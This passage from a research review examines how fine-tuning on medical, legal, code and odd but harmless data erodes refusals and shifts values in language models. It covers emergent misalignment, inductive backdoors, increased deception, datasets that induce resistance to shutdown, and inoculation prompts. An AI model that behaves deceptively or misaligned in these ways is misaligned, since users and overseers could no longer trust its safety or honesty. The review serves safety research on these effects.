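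| Training | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

With ordinary training, the first three stages lowered the safety score by 13.1, 16.8 and 17.9 points. The losses grew, as the curvature argument predicts, but far more slowly than the 1, 3 and 5 of the simple example. The next two stages lowered the score by 10.9 and 7.8 points, and the team attributes these smaller losses to the score approaching a floor. General knowledge, measured by the MMLU exam, fell only from 46.1 to 44.8 over the first three stages. Mistral-7B-Instruct's safety score fell similarly, from 88.7 to 39.2 after three stages.

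It is hard to tell how much of this decline comes from lost refusals, because the safety score averages a refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a measure of freedom from social bias. Even if refusals had fallen from 100% to zero, the average would have dropped by only 33.3 points, so truthfulness and bias must account for at least 14.5 of the 47.8 points lost by the third stage.

The starting average of 91.4 is also puzzling because it requires a truthfulness score of at least 74, whereas Li and Lee measured 44.6 for the same model on a multiple-choice version of the test. Guo and colleagues may have scored truthfulness differently, but they also use 91.4 as the starting refusal rate when they calculate the threshold for repairs, so the numbers may describe refusals alone, despite the stated definition.

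A more basic limitation is that the experiment doesn't separate the effects of changing fields from those of additional training. Separating them would require a copy of the model trained for equally long on medicine alone, or on ordinary instructions. The experiment also doesn't test the effect of a domain's rarity, since medicine, law and programming are all well represented in English text.

The order of the fields made little difference. All six orders of medicine, law and code gave final scores between 40.5 and 44.9, a spread not much larger than the variation between seeds. The two lowest scores came from the orders that ended with medicine.

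Bach and colleagues found more variation in a similar experiment. They trained three chat models on Dolly, arithmetic, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. Averaged over the four stages, the share of unsafe answers was 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.6% for Qwen3-4B. When they trained Llama on random subsets of the same data, the rate was 31.9% in the original order, 7.8% with medicine before arithmetic and 15.5% with reading comprehension second. These differences suggest that order may matter, but they are uncertain because results varied widely between stages.

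### Blocking the harmful part of each update

SafeAnchor's protective method applies the theory of forgetting directly. It first estimates which directions in the LoRA weights matter for safety, using 500 examples of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. For each layer, it computes the Fisher information matrix

F = average of ∇log p(y | x) · ∇log p(y | x)ᵀ

where x is a request, y is the correct answer and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the LoRA weights. F serves as a substitute for the curvature H. The method keeps the leading eigenvectors of F, which are the directions in which small changes most affect these answers. On average, about eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the total.

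If the columns of a matrix V are those directions, the method replaces each training gradient g with

g − VVᵀg

which removes the part of the update that lies along them. It relaxes this rule in layers that matter less for safety and adds a penalty for changing the model's answers to the 500 examples. After each field, it tests refusals on 200 other requests and briefly retrains on safety examples if the rate has fallen by more than 5%.

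The strict form of the projection accounts for most of the benefit. Without the penalty or the retraining, it left the Llama model with a safety score of 79.6 after three fields, compared with 43.6 for ordinary training. This supports the idea that much of the damage occurs along a few directions. The strict projection also lowered average performance on the new fields from 62.7 to 58.3, but the full method recovered most of that loss.

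Guo and colleagues did not report a control that blocks the same number of random directions. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran a comparable control in their work on low-resource languages, where they froze half of the weight columns during continued pretraining. The 7B model's average safety score barely changed, from 85.1 to 85.0, when they froze the columns most important for English instructions. It fell to 83.5 when they froze random columns and to 79.7 with full training, so about 70% of the protection came simply from changing fewer weights.

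## What happens after fine-tuning on technical texts and programming languages

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on medicine, law and code in turn, and it became less safe at every stage, but they had no control trained on ordinary instructions. Three other studies included one, and all three trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA. Cao and colleagues used medical exam questions (MedQA), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and coding requests (Code-Alpaca). Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, used MedQA, GSM8K and OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability* (also known as *Accidental Misalignment*), covered law, cybersecurity and electrical engineering.

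| Study | Training data | Examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | MedQA | 1,600 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| | GSM8K | 1,600 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| | Code-Alpaca | 1,600 | 0.7% | 38.9% |
| | Alpaca (control) | 1,600 | 0.7% | 46.9% |
| Asif and Mohammadi Amiri | MedQA | not stated | not stated | 35.0% |
| | GSM8K | not stated | not stated | 36.0% |
| | OpenOrca (control) | not stated | not stated | 37.0% |
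| Pandey and colleagues | Law | 500 | 18.8% | 21.7% |
| | Cybersecurity | 476 | 18.8% | 21.7% |
| | Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 18.8% | 20.0% |
| | Alpaca (control) | 52,002 | 18.8% | 20.4% |

The rates can be compared only within a study because each study uses a different measure. The first group shows harmful compliance averaged over three seeds, the second non-refusals on AdvBench, and the third the average success rate of three automated attacks. No specialist dataset did clearly more damage to safety than general instructions in any of the three studies.

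### The conflict over medical exam questions

Fine-tuning on MedQA hardly affected refusals in any of the eight models Cao and colleagues tested. Across 24 runs, harmful compliance changed by between −5.6 and +3.8 points. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, whose paper mainly proposes a way to protect refusals during training, found far more damage from ordinary LoRA training. Their MedQA-trained model failed to refuse 35% of AdvBench requests, and 33% and 38% of the requests in two other test sets. For comparison, training it on ten openly harmful examples raised the AdvBench figure to 70.5%.

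The two studies disagree about arithmetic as much as they do about medicine, but they roughly agree about general instructions. An explanation of the conflict has to account for why narrow exercises did as much damage as general instructions in one study and almost none in the other.

The choice of test requests cannot explain much of the gap, since AdvBench also supplied 520 of Cao and colleagues' 720 harmful requests. The starting rates may differ somewhat. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri give no rate for the original model with their MedQA results, but a log of another training run on the same model starts at 7%, ten times the rate in Cao and colleagues' study. If the MedQA run also started at 7%, the rate still rose by about 28 points.

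Longer training is a more promising explanation. Cao and colleagues trained for 200 steps of eight examples each, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri do not report the number of examples or the learning rate for their MedQA runs. Their training log, which does not name its data, shows an attack success rate of 17% at checkpoint 200 and 41% at checkpoint 1,000. Guo and colleagues' medical training was also longer, and it lowered their Llama 2 model's safety score by 13 points. However, the runs in which Cao and colleagues found no loss of refusals showed no sign of a slow decline, as the median rise in harmful compliance was zero after 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps.

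Different scoring methods could also contribute. In Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's results, attack successes and refusals always add up to 100%, so an answer that neither refused nor helped had to count as one or the other. Cao and colleagues put such answers in separate classes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw a model trained on multiple-choice questions answer harmful requests with single letters, which the two methods could score differently.

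Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also rated how harmful each answer was, but these ratings are hard to reconcile with the refusal rates they report. After MedQA training with the protective method, the model refused 96% of AdvBench requests, yet 24% of its answers were rated at or near the maximum for harm. At least 20% of the answers must therefore have been counted as refusals and also rated extremely harmful.

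A final possibility is the chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's answer. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with an attack that manipulates how the model samples words. The attack succeeded on 1.4% of requests with the template and 18.4% without it. Cao and colleagues trained every model with its own template. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri say only that they prompted each model family consistently.

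Cao and colleagues' result is the better supported of the two. They ran each experiment with three seeds, published the settings and the result of every run, and used two judge models, which agreed on 98.7% of the answers from the seven main models. The result is good evidence that a short LoRA run on exam questions leaves refusals largely intact, but it doesn't show that a run five or ten times as long would too. Training on MedQA and GSM8K for 200, 1,000 and 5,000 steps, with and without the template, would test the two most plausible explanations.

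### Medical models and medical hazards

A medical model might keep refusing ordinary harmful requests but still answer those that draw on medical knowledge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, collected 1,100 hazardous medical requests in ten categories, including covert poisoning and deliberate overdose, and tested public models on them. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the requests. A medical version called UltraMedical gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, but another medical fine-tune of the same size did so for 4.8%.

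The field was the same in both cases, so the large difference must come from something else, such as the training recipe, the type of examples or the starting model. These are finished models from different developers, at least one of whom started from a base model rather than a chat model. Two models from the Aloe project gave unsafe answers at similar rates, 23.9% of the requests for the Llama version and 22.6% for the Qwen version, although the ordinary chat models from those families had very different rates, 1.6% and 20.7%. This would make sense if the Aloe models had learned most of their safety behavior from the project's own training.

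Li and colleagues argue that medical training also makes unsafe answers more specific and easier to act on, but their overall figures don't support this. Concrete harmful guidance appeared in 78% of UltraMedical's unsafe answers and 90% of those from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. UltraMedical gave dangerous guidance far more often because it gave many more unsafe answers.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about UltraMedical, finding it consistently safer than its counterpart, while three other medical models (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) were less safe. The benchmark tests models that control a robotic health attendant, so its requests differ from questions about poisons and doses. A medical model's result on one kind of hazard may be a poor predictor of its result on another.

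Chhabra and colleagues tested public models for medicine, law and finance on general and specialist requests. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded without an attack.

| Model and field | General requests | Requests from the field |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% | 28.8% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% | 20.0% |
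| Gemma 2, finance | 21% | 71.8% |

A developer who tested the three Llama models only on general requests would have found nothing wrong. But the paper gives no rates for the original chat models, which may also have answered many of the specialist requests. The rates on specialist requests also don't correspond to how physically dangerous the subject is. Finance had the lowest rate among the Llama models and the highest among the Gemma models.

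### Law, cybersecurity and electrical engineering

Pandey and colleagues studied which features of a dataset make a model more vulnerable. They fine-tuned Llama on the four harmless datasets in the first table and on two harmful ones, then tested it with three automated attacks, which rewrite a harmful request until the model complies. The results therefore measure resistance to attack, which can fall even if the model still refuses plainly worded requests.

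Success rates differ little between the harmless datasets. The largest increase was five points, from 13.8% to 18.8%, after training on law or cybersecurity. Every success rate in the main results is a multiple of 1.25%, which fits a test of 80 requests, so five points would be four requests. With one model per dataset, that is too few to show that law is riskier than general instructions.

The training was also gentle. Pandey and colleagues used a quarter of Cao and colleagues' learning rate and stopped each run when the training loss reached 1.3, to bring all the models to a comparable level. As a result, the ordinary instructions in Alpaca barely affected this model's refusals, though they had badly weakened them in the other study. This makes the experiment poorly suited to testing whether specialist text does more damage than ordinary instructions.

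If closeness to hazardous material matters, cybersecurity training should have made the model more willing to help with cybercrime in particular. A breakdown by subject offers a small test of this. The attack that produced the five-point increase was the least successful of the three against the original model. Under that attack, successful cybercrime requests rose from six to seven out of 16 after cybersecurity training, and successful copyright requests rose from two to four out of 21. The law-trained model complied with one fewer cybercrime request than the original did.

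Across all six datasets, attack success was higher where answers were longer and where prompts and answers contained more toxic language. It was lower where prompts were more positive in tone and where answers used a wider variety of words. The strongest correlations had a magnitude of about 0.71. The similarity between prompts and answers made no difference.

These correlations mostly reflect the difference between the harmful and harmless datasets. The two harmful datasets had the most toxic prompts and by far the highest attack success rates, 42.5% and 61.7%. Based on the correlations, the law data should have been among the safest in the harmless group because they had short, varied answers and very little toxic language, but they tied for the highest attack success rate in that group.

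The reported p-values also make the correlations look more certain than they are. Pandey and colleagues give p = 0.0009 for a correlation of 0.714, which requires 18 independent observations. They had only six datasets and may have counted each one once per attack. With six observations, the same correlation has a p-value of about 0.11. Another analysis suggests that toxic prompts act by changing the model's internal activations, but it depends on the same six datasets. These results don't give developers a reliable way to rank harmless technical texts by risk.

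### Ordinary programming data

Code-Alpaca pairs everyday coding requests with answers. The dataset is harmless, unlike the insecure code that can cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on it substantially weakened refusals in most of the models Cao and colleagues tested. The table shows compliance with harmful requests, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Before | MedQA | GSM8K | Code-Alpaca | Alpaca | Code minus Alpaca (points) |
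|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 38.9% | 46.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 28.4% | 25.6% | +2.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 82.5% | 65.7% | +16.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 14.5% | 20.6% | −6.1 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 28.4% | 9.0% | 23.0% | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 19.7% | 20.6% | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 15.3% | 17.0% | −1.7 |
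| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 19.2% | 19.3% | −0.1 |

The last column is R − C, with code as the specialist data and Alpaca as the control. It averages −1.4 points, so code was about as damaging as general instructions overall. The results differed widely between models, with code doing much more damage than Alpaca in Ministral and much less in OLMo. Some of this is variation between runs. For example, Qwen3-14B's three code-trained versions complied with 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8% of the requests.

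Full fine-tuning on the same code eroded safety considerably more, at least with the settings Cao and colleagues chose. Harmful compliance reached 77% to 80% in Llama-3.1-8B and 55% to 71% in Qwen3-8B. Training all of a model's weights on a programming language is therefore likely to weaken safety more than the LoRA results in the table suggest.

### Separating the field from the format

MedQA is task-style data and Code-Alpaca is instruction-style data, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the field, medicine or code, from the effect of the format. Format explains the general pattern better than field does, but OLMo's large loss after arithmetic training shows that a narrow format doesn't guarantee that safety behavior survives.

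The best way to separate the two would be to train one model on medical exam questions and another on open-ended medical conversations covering the same facts. None of these studies did that. The contrast between UltraMedical and the milder medical fine-tune suggests that two medical datasets can have very different effects, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The evidence on hazardous subjects is similarly incomplete. Fine-tuning on MedQA, which covers drugs and diseases, did little damage in Cao and colleagues' runs, so a medical subject isn't enough to weaken refusals. In Pandey and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on cybersecurity had the same effect as fine-tuning on law, although cybersecurity is closer to the harmful requests. A fair test would keep the format fixed and vary only the subject, for example by comparing open-ended questions about poisons with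 ones about soil chemistry.

There is even less evidence on whether a domain's obscurity affects safety behavior. Medicine, law, finance, security, arithmetic and common programming languages all have plenty of English text, and none of these experiments compared a well-known branch of a field with an obscure one. Their results are for specialist data and may not hold for obscure data, such as the maintenance manuals of a rare machine.

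### Esoteric programming languages

No published study appears to have measured refusals after fine-tuning on an esoteric programming language, one invented as a puzzle or a joke. Existing work tests whether models can write programs in such languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) includes Brainfuck, which has eight single-character instructions. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested coding agents on 80 tasks in each of four languages from that benchmark. The tasks would suit an introductory programming course, and their difficulty comes entirely from the unfamiliar language.

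That property makes esoteric languages unusually well suited to the missing experiment. A researcher can keep the task the same and change only the language of the answer, without the translation errors that complicate comparisons between human languages. The subject also stays equally far from hazardous topics in each language.

The experiment would need about 1,600 new tasks of this kind, to match Cao and colleagues' runs, with solutions in both Python and Brainfuck. The 80 existing tasks could then show whether the model had learned the language. Each solution would appear once as bare code and once with an English explanation, which gives four training sets:

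| | Bare code | Code with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Common language | Python | Python and English |
| Rare language | Brainfuck | Brainfuck and English |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of the rare language, and comparing the columns that of the answer format. A fifth model, trained on Alpaca, would test whether the training was strong enough to weaken refusals at all, a point on which Pandey and colleagues' experiment fell short.

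The main difficulty is that a Brainfuck program usually needs many more characters than a Python program for the same task, so the Brainfuck models would train on more tokens. Using only tasks with short solutions would reduce this difference, and a Python run with extra examples could show how much the remaining difference matters.

Comparing Brainfuck with a second rare language could help separate the effect of a language's rarity from the effect of how hard its text is to predict. Programs in Shakespeare, another of the four languages, look like the script of a play, with named characters and dialogue. Their individual words might be easier for a model to predict than Brainfuck's symbols. Measuring the model's loss on each dataset before fine-tuning would show whether this is true.

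A model trained on bare Brainfuck might also respond to a harmful request with a string of symbols, so the team should count incoherent answers separately.

Cao and colleagues' results can be used to estimate roughly how many runs are needed. Llama's harmful compliance after fine-tuning on Code-Alpaca had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points between seeds. With five runs per training set, 440 test requests and compliance near 39%, the standard error of a difference between two datasets would be about 4.0 points. The rare language would have to change compliance by about eight points for the difference to be significant, or somewhat less if the analysis pairs the models' answers to the same requests.

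## What happens to values after fine-tuning on unusual but harmless text

Cao and colleagues found that training on the harmless coding requests in Code-Alpaca made most of the models they tested more willing to help with harmful requests. Training on other code can change the values a model expresses when it answers harmless questions, even if its refusals stay largely intact.

### Emergent misalignment

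Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer had a security flaw that no comment pointed out. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including praise for Nazi ideology and a suggestion to hire a hitman. The original model gave none. The team first reported this effect in 2025 and calls it emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, and the effect was nearly absent in weaker models.

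The models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicit harmful requests. Models the team trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but without the same broad misalignment. Testing only refusals would have missed the damage from the insecure code.

Insecure code is not benign data, because it puts users at risk without their knowledge. Training on secure code did not produce a similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, such as for teaching. The team therefore suspects that the intent implied by the answers matters more than the code itself.

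Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured refusals and values side by side. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and scored eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If r is the rate of a behavior before training and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

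Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means the behavior now occurs every time. Averaged over the datasets, Gemma-3-12B's refusal rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, which looks like a slight gain in safety. Its shift in deception was 0.587. For a model that deceived in half of the test cases before training, a shift of that size would mean deceiving in 79% of them afterwards.

The average refusal rate may hide rises and falls that cancel out, and many of the test questions call for a correct answer instead of a refusal. A single score for values can also hide changes. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight original questions in this study, but their discrimination score shifted by 0.18.

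### Old names for birds

For the bird-name experiment in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 for three passes over 208 harmless examples. Each example paired a question asking for the name of a bird species with a name that people used in the 19th century but no longer use.

The fine-tuned model then behaved in unrelated conversations as if it were the 19th century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct only between 1876 and 1889.

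Two other datasets had comparable effects. After training on the former German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia, the model behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. After training to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, it gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Inside the model, features (recurring patterns in its activations) related to Israel in general had become stronger, but features for Israeli food had not. The team repeated some experiments on open models, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4.1.

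A model that answers as someone from the 1880s gets facts wrong, such as the number of states, and it might also express that period's opinions about women or race. The example is realistic for specialist data, since a museum could easily fine-tune a model on its old catalogs.

### Unpopular tastes and crude answers

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 to state unpopular preferences in music, architecture and similar subjects, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The trained model gave misaligned answers to an average of 15.9% of the questions from the original emergent misalignment work. Training on popular preferences, stated in the same contexts and with the same force, produced notably less misalignment. The effect persisted when the training answers expressed the unpopular tastes mildly and explained them at length,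 and it also occurred in Qwen2.5-32B.

Woodruff got the idea for the dataset, and some of its entries, from models that were already misaligned, which tended to express unpopular tastes. The result therefore shows that this particular set of odd opinions can cause misalignment, though another set might not. A reader of the post objected that the model might have learned to say unpopular things rather than evil ones. Many evil opinions are also unpopular, so telling the two apart would require questions whose popular answer is harmful.

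In an afternoon's experiment reported in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, on 200 questions with correct but scatological answers, such as "dog poo" for something one might find on a pavement. The fine-tuned model then answered each of the eight standard questions 200 times. Harmful answers were rare but more frequent than in the original model, and the worst included a wish to hack into government systems and advice to mix household cleaning products.

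Owain Evans, who co-wrote the emergent misalignment work, objected that fine-tuning on benign data can also produce 1% to 2% misaligned answers on these questions. He suggested a control with similar questions and ordinary answers. Bostock added one, which produced fewer harmful answers than the crude data did.

The control data were still less surprising to the model than the crude data. The loss started at about 6 nats (the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms) on the crude answers and about 3 on the ordinary ones, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 1 in 400 and 1 in 20. Both runs ended near 1 nat, so training reduced the loss by about 5 nats on the crude answers and 2 on the ordinary ones. The crude data may have had a larger effect simply because the model had more to learn from them.

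Another weakness is that a GPT-4.1 mini judge rated how harmful the answers were. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports that models from major companies mark down crude language even when told to judge only the content. Crude wording in the answers could therefore raise the harm score a little, but it would not explain the advice about cleaning products.

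### One-sided answers about economics

Economics answers in dry academic prose are far less odd than either of these datasets. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were factually defensible, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set separately, then asked it about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. A judge model scored the political leaning of each answer from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score, where negative numbers are shifts to the right.

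| Training data | Examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |

The models trained on balanced answers also ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1. As with the English control, this means that part of the rightward shift comes from something other than the answers' slant, and that the measured leftward shift probably understates the effect of left-leaning answers.

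Some answers were extreme. After right-leaning training, the model's average extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on a set of leading questions about hard-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on hard-left questions. A shift to the right alone would not produce both increases, so the model may also have lost some of its general restraint.

The effect was much smaller in Gemma-3 12B, at −0.04 and +0.09. When an equal amount of ordinary assistant data was added to GPT-4.1's training, significant shifts remained in two of ten subject areas after right-leaning training and in all ten after left-leaning training. Three other judge models gave almost the same pattern of scores. Scores on an external opinion survey also moved slightly in the expected directions, from +0.05 to +0.01 and +0.07. Arithmetic scores stayed within a point of the original in all the political models, so a capability test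 would not have revealed the shifts.

Tone alone also had an effect. The team rewrote accurate answers to 100 food safety questions in the voice of a wellness magazine without changing their content. After training on the rewritten answers, GPT-4.1 was less likely to contradict users with dangerous delusions (its pushback score fell from 0.74 to 0.58). Its measured credulity also rose by 0.27 on neutral questions, where it should not have changed, so part of the credulity score probably reflects the new tone.

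The economics data contain a politely worded opinion, and the model's values shift toward it. This is evidence that harmless text can alter values, but not that rare or obscure text is more likely to do so.

### How common such effects are

An experiment in which fine-tuning on odd data changes a model's values shows only that this can happen. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each that look fairly ordinary but make a model more likely to show one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read a selection of 64 predicted the side effect 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also cites a commercial case in which data on business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, a problem discovered after the model's release.

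This large number does not measure how often ordinary data have side effects, because the team used automated searches to find datasets that did. The threshold was also low, since a dataset could qualify if the behavior's rate rose above the margin of error around the original rate and the behavior appeared in at least three test answers.

Matched controls give a better idea of the usual case. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and the average shift in values was close to zero. Their learning rate was a twentieth of the one Cao and colleagues used, but the same settings produced large shifts in some models when the answers were bad. The average shift with bad answers ranged from 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B.

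One result with human-written technical text is less reassuring. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on either the highest-voted or the most down-voted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both sets produced some broad misalignment, although the down-voted answers produced more. The highest-voted answers are about as close to an ordinary specialist dataset as this literature comes.

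The difference may lie in who wrote the answers. Forum chemists do not write like a chat assistant. Fraser and colleagues found that training on human-written answers damaged refusals much more than training on the model's own answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that some emergent misalignment may be catastrophic forgetting, in which patterns from pretraining return. If so, the chemistry model could have become less safe without learning anything bad from the forum.

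Measurement error is another possibility. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on several real, benign datasets, and the usual test classified the results as emergent misalignment. After reading the answers, they concluded that the test overcounts because it includes kinds of response that do not reflect a broad change, though they maintain that their result still stands. Interpreting a low rate of misalignment after training on harmless data therefore requires both a matched control and a person to read the answers.

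### Inferring the speaker

Betley, Cocola and colleagues propose that training on old bird names makes the model behave like the sort of speaker who would use them. Pretraining has taught it to imitate many kinds of writer, and the helpful assistant is only one of them. Their argument is loosely Bayesian. Let A be the ordinary assistant, O a speaker from the 19th century, and D the set of questions xᵢ with answers yᵢ. Then

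P(O | D) / P(A | D) = P(O) / P(A) × Πᵢ [p(yᵢ | xᵢ, O) / p(yᵢ | xᵢ, A)]

The first ratio on the right is small because safety and instruction training strongly favor the assistant, but the product can overwhelm it. If the old-fashioned speaker were only twice as likely as the assistant to give each answer, 208 independent examples would multiply the odds by 2²⁰⁸, or about 4 × 10⁶². This calculation only roughly resembles fine-tuning, but it shows how a small, consistent dataset could have a large effect.

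The formula doesn't explain why fine-tuning favors a wholly 19th-century speaker over one who is old-fashioned only about birds, since both fit the data equally well. The team suggests that this is because pretraining contains many 19th-century writers and none who are old-fashioned only about birds. They add that a short LoRA run probably keeps the model close to patterns it already has. However, LoRA cannot be the whole reason for such broad changes. In noisy tests on insecure code, *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* still found misalignment at high LoRA ranks, where the method restricts training much less.

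Soligo and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They found that training a model to misbehave in only one domain required an additional penalty in the training objective. The broadly misaligned version reached a lower loss and was less sensitive to small disturbances, so ordinary training tends to produce it.

Prompting experiments also support the idea that models infer a speaker. When Graham and colleagues put five of the economics examples in the prompt of the original GPT-4.1, its answers on other subjects generally shifted in the same direction as after fine-tuning, but less. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, found that a few biographical facts in a prompt were enough to change the identity a model adopted. Neither experiment changed any weights, so the association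 between the text and a kind of speaker must have existed already.

The inferred speaker can be quite specific. A model that Graham and colleagues trained on snobbish praise of classical music moved to the political right on some subjects and to the left on the environment, a mix of views that fits a professor better than a political party. On a poster about the work, they describe the models as adopting particular personas but acknowledge that they do not yet know the mechanism. A weakness of this explanation is that one can usually think of a speaker who fits the result after an experiment. Betley, Cocola and colleagues do not claim they can predict the outcome for a new dataset.

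### Surprise and inoculation prompting

The other explanation is that unlikely answers, whoever might have written them, require larger changes to the model, and large changes may affect its behavior on other topics. The crude answers fit this explanation because their starting loss was 6 nats. The lack of misalignment after training on secure code or popular tastes also fits, because those answers are close to what a chat model would write anyway.

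Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, made training data less surprising without altering the answers. They added a system prompt that asked for the unwanted trait during training, then removed it for the test. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on arithmetic answers written in Spanish, in capital letters. Without an inoculation prompt, the model learned both habits. When they added the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the training data, the model later answered in English but often still used capitals.

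The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and from examples of cheating on tasks. It also worked for answers expressing unpopular tastes, even though those answers contain nothing malicious. The team's explanation is that the prompt makes what the model would write closer to the training data, so there is less pressure to change its behavior everywhere.

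The prompt's wording has to fit the trait. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code worked, but a placebo of similar form, saying only that users often ask for code, did not. In another experiment, the team first taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant named Bob answers in Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" could then keep the model from learning to answer in Spanish as a general habit. A similar prompt for Alice, whom the model had learned to associate with capital letters, had a weaker effect.

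These results fit both the surprise account and speaker inference. A prompt that describes an evil assistant makes the answers more predictable, but it also supplies a speaker who would give them, so the model need not infer that its usual assistant is like that. The team itself describes the prompt as explaining away the malice that the model "perceives" in the data. Inoculation prompting therefore shows that context during training matters, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

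A variation on the crude dataset provides evidence against the idea that surprise alone causes misalignment. Another experimenter rewrote the dataset's answers in mystical language, so that the farmer spreading manure became "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". This raised the starting loss to about 7 nats, but training on the new version produced less misalignment. If loss alone determined the damage, misalignment should have increased, though this was only one small, informal run. The economics answers are also evidence against this idea, since academic prose about taxes should not be very surprising to GPT-4.1.

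How surprising the text is to the model may still affect how much its values change, while the direction of the change depends on the kind of speaker the text implies. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as a model's loss on narrowly harmful training data fell, so it matters how much the model learns. Bach and colleagues found that training examples with large gradients did more damage to refusals, although short answers complicated that result.

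### What the explanations predict for a rare language

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on ordinary recipes in Amharic. The text may be as surprising to the model as the crude answers were, with a typical token probability of 1 in 400, or a loss of 6 nats. The surprise account then predicts a wide change, larger than the same recipes in English would cause.

Speaker inference, by contrast, predicts that harmless text will not shift the model's values just because it is unusual. The formula depends on whether one speaker is more likely than another to have written the text, and a helpful assistant is just as likely as a cruel one to write a lentil recipe in Amharic. If both give each token a probability of 1 in 400, every ratio in the product is 1 and the odds between the two speakers stay the same, however high the loss. Fine-tuning on ordinary text in a rare language would therefore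 be a good test of which explanation is right, provided that the answers keep the tone of a chat assistant.

None of the experiments on values described here used a rare language. The Spanish arithmetic answers come closest to a test of language itself. After training on a version with half of the answers in Spanish and half in French, GPT-4.1 replied to unrelated prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. The choice of language can evidently spread beyond the training topic. But Tan and colleagues tracked only language and capital letters in that experiment, so it doesn't show whether the model's values changed.

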